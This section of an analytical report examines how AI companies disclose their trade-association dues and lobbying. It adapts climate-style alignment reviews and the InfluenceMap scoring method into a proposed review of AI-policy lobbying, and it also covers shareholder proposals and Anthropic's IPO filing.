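Of the four, only Microsoft discloses what its dues paid for. It asks every association to which it pays at least $25,000 a year how much of the money went on lobbying or political contributions that aren't tax-deductible. Microsoft paid the US Chamber of Commerce between $500,000 and $999,999 in fiscal 2024, and the Chamber used $283,500 of it for those purposes, or between 28% and 57%. Tech:NYC used $3,600. The total across all 20 groups was about $650,000, less than a tenth of what Microsoft now spends on its own federal lobbying in a year.

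These figures are close to what a rater would need to judge a company's responsibility for an association's lobbying. But the list omits the Business Software Alliance, which named Microsoft as a member in its August 2025 letter against SB 53. Microsoft may have paid the alliance from another department's budget, which the list doesn't cover.

Microsoft's *Public policy engagement* says the company doesn't donate to candidates, but its principles, amended in August 2025, provide for political spending from corporate funds. One of the two may be out of date.

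Amazon is the most candid about why it funds trade associations. In its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025), it says that many of the groups "engage in indirect lobbying on behalf of the Company", and that its support should advance policies that suit its interests. This makes it hard for Amazon to argue that an association's lobbying is unrelated to its members. The company also reports spending $17.73 million on federal lobbying and $9.66 million on government relations in the states and Washington, D.C.

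Amazon's itemised political gifts for 2025 include $5,000 to Bill Cunningham, who later sponsored the Illinois liability shield, and $250 to Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. Donations this small are weak evidence of Amazon's views on AI safety, and Cunningham was one of dozens of Illinois politicians on the list. Amazon's $50,000 gift to TechNet's political committee in California is more informative because it ties the company more closely to TechNet than dues alone would.

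The best-known statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, such as OpenAI's of June 2026 on super PACs, concern political money rather than trade association dues. Anthropic itself announced its first $20 million for Public First Action and gave its reasons, including the "vast resources" flowing to opposing groups. It has also set up AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties and relies on voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The evidence that the two companies belonged to TechNet, the Business Software Alliance or ITI comes from those associations and from journalists.

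### Alignment reviews

Investors concerned about climate change ask companies for an alignment review as well as a list of their trade associations. In the review, a company compares each association's climate positions with its own or with the Paris Agreement's goal, publishes the differences and says what it will do about them. In 2018, PRI, a UN-backed network of investors, suggested questions for these reviews, including how much the company pays the association, how much of that money is spent on lobbying, whether the company sits on the association's board, what it has done to change the association's position and under what circumstances it would leave.

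The oil company Shell published a fairly good review of its trade association memberships in April 2019. It compared its positions with those of 19 associations and found that it agreed with nine, partly disagreed with nine and materially disagreed with one, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, which it said it would leave the following year. Shell stayed in the American Petroleum Institute, with which it partly disagreed, so the review didn't settle whether the company was doing enough. But readers could see which disagreements Shell acknowledged and which it was willing to accept.

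Microsoft's climate report of January 2024 was much weaker. According to InfluenceMap, it covered only US associations, leaving out BusinessEurope and the Business Council of Canada. It disclosed that Microsoft belonged to the US Chamber of Commerce, which regularly opposes climate policies, but didn't mention that a Microsoft executive sat on the Chamber's board.

Google says in its *2023 Environmental Report* (2023) that it assesses whether its participation in trade associations fits the goals of the Paris Agreement. The company evidently has some process for comparing itself with its associations, and could apply it to AI bills and publish the results.

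#### How InfluenceMap checks them

InfluenceMap's *Assessment of Corporate Climate Policy Engagement Disclosures* (2024) describes two indicators, the first of which is accuracy. Analysts compare what a company discloses about its own lobbying and its associations' lobbying with the evidence in InfluenceMap's database, and rate each part green, yellow or red. On associations, a company gets green if it describes the positions of every group active on climate policy, with one omission allowed, and red if it describes none. The lists of association names that Google and Meta publish would get red under an AI version of this test.

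The second indicator is the quality of the review, if the company has published one. The indicator has seven criteria, each worth two points for green, one for yellow and none for red. The right-hand column shows the scores for an invented company that reviews its associations honestly every year but never acts on the results.

| Criterion | Requirement for green | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
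| Monitoring | A review or a detailed update at least once a year | 2 |
| Method | Clear criteria based on the 1.5°C goal, with reasons for each judgment | 2 |
| Framework for disagreements | States which steps the company will take and when | 0 |
| Own lobbying: identify | Reports every conflict with the goal | 2 |
| Own lobbying: act | Corrects every conflict, or has none | 2 |
| Associations: identify | Reports every association at odds with the goal | 2 |
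| Associations: act | Acts on every such case, or has none | 0 |
| Total | 14 points | 10, or 71% |

The company gets 71% without objecting to anything its associations do. That is defensible for a measure of openness, but the score does not measure support for climate policy. PRI also notes that a company can be very open about lobbying that does harm. The identification test is strict, however, because a company that misses one association with a LobbyMap score below 50 gets a red.

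InfluenceMap lists several steps a company can take when it disagrees with its trade association. It can argue its case inside the association, contradict it in public, withhold funding, suspend its membership or leave. It can also form a rival coalition, or require the association to stay out of issues on which its members disagree. The last step would be particularly useful in AI, where TechNet and ITI have both taken positions that at least one developer rejected.

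In 2021, the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on sustainability, checked whether each company had a policy on what to do when its associations oppose climate policies. This counted for 1% of the performance assessment. Whether the company funded such associations or sat on their boards counted for 2%, and whether the company itself publicly supported or obstructed climate policies counted for another 2%. The low weight for a written policy seems right, since a policy is easy to write and may never lead to action.

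Microsoft comes closer than Google to passing an AI version of the question. It reviews its memberships every year and says it won't support groups that spend "an abundance of their resources" working against its business interests and policy agenda. A rater therefore has some reason to think that the groups it still pays mostly agree with it. But an association could oppose every AI safety bill without hurting Microsoft's business, and the rule wouldn't require Microsoft to act. Google describes only its right to stop paying groups that misuse its money for politics.

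### A review for an AI developer

Climate reviews depend on the Paris goal, and AI has no equivalent goal. A developer could still compare its trade associations' positions with its own stated positions, which would provide evidence for a consistency score. The table shows the columns such a review might have, with one entry filled in using public facts about Anthropic and ITI.

| Column | Entry |
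|---|---|
| Issue and date | Three bills on chip exports, early September 2026 |
| Developer's position | Supported all three |
| Association and tie | ITI; member |
| Dues and share used for lobbying | For Anthropic to supply; Microsoft paid ITI $100,000 to $499,000 in fiscal 2024, of which $81,375 went on lobbying or political spending |
| Association's position | Asked Congress to remove the bills from the annual defence bill |
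| Difference | Complete |
| Action | Left the association within about a week |

This row is easy to fill in because Anthropic left and journalists reported it. A row on TechNet and SB 53 would give readers more new information. Anthropic would have to say whether it was still a TechNet member in September 2025 and whether it had objected.

Google's row on SB 315 would have a different gap, in the column for the developer's own position. If a company leaves this column empty, readers can't tell whether it disagrees with its association, so the review should require a position on every safety bill that one of the company's associations lobbied on. A company could answer "no position", but it would have to do so openly, next to the association's letter that its dues helped pay for.

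### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of US companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most are requests that the board may ignore even if they pass. In proposals on lobbying, shareholders usually ask the company to disclose more, not to change its position.

ICCR, a coalition of faith-based and other investors, has published one such proposal to Amazon, based on figures up to 2023. According to the proposal, Amazon reported its state lobbying and named 656 associations, social welfare groups and nonprofits, but did not say how much it paid them or how much they spent on lobbying. ICCR also published a similar proposal to Alphabet, Google's parent company, asking for a report on direct lobbying, lobbying through other groups and appeals to the public. According to that proposal, Alphabet had lobbied in at least 39 states in 2022 and listed 368 groups that it supported.

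Amazon's board opposed an earlier lobbying proposal, arguing that the company already reported its spending every year, including the groups that got at least $10,000, and had processes to oversee lobbying and deal with conflicts. This answers the criticism that nobody oversees the lobbying, but investors still can't see which conflicts the company found, and they can't judge the process without seeing at least some of its results.

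At Microsoft's 2024 meeting, a shareholder proposal on how the company obtains data for its AI won more than 36% of votes, and its sponsors brought it back in 2025. The vote shows that a large minority will vote against management on AI disclosure. It isn't evidence that investors want an alignment review, because the proposal concerned privacy and copyright rather than lobbying.

The same level of support for a shareholder proposal can mean different things at different companies, because founders control most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta but not at Amazon or Microsoft. A proposal at Alphabet or Meta can therefore win over most outside investors and still lose.

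### Anthropic's offering documents

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). In its registration statement, published on 26 October, the company said that it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). It warned that this could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It listed investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas among the possible consequences.

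Companies list a wide range of risks in offering documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic expects retaliation. But Anthropic had already been in several disputes with the government, including a court case over the Pentagon's supply chain label. It told investors that its advocacy may cost them money and that it will continue anyway. This is a stronger commitment than a blog post because investors can sue over misleading statements in an offering document.

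The filing is also a public statement about AI risk, and a rater should compare it with what Anthropic tells other audiences. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. According to the post, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing and says it won't slow the development of frontier models on its own. A company can consistently refuse to slow down alone while calling for regulation that would make everyone slow down together. The change of emphasis is harder to excuse, because Amodei had been warning the public so urgently a month earlier.

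Anthropic's new shareholders will have little power to demand a lobbying alignment review. A special share gives the founders, acting together, 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares Anthropic issues. Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares. A proposal on lobbying could therefore pass only with the founders' support, and they could publish the review without a vote.
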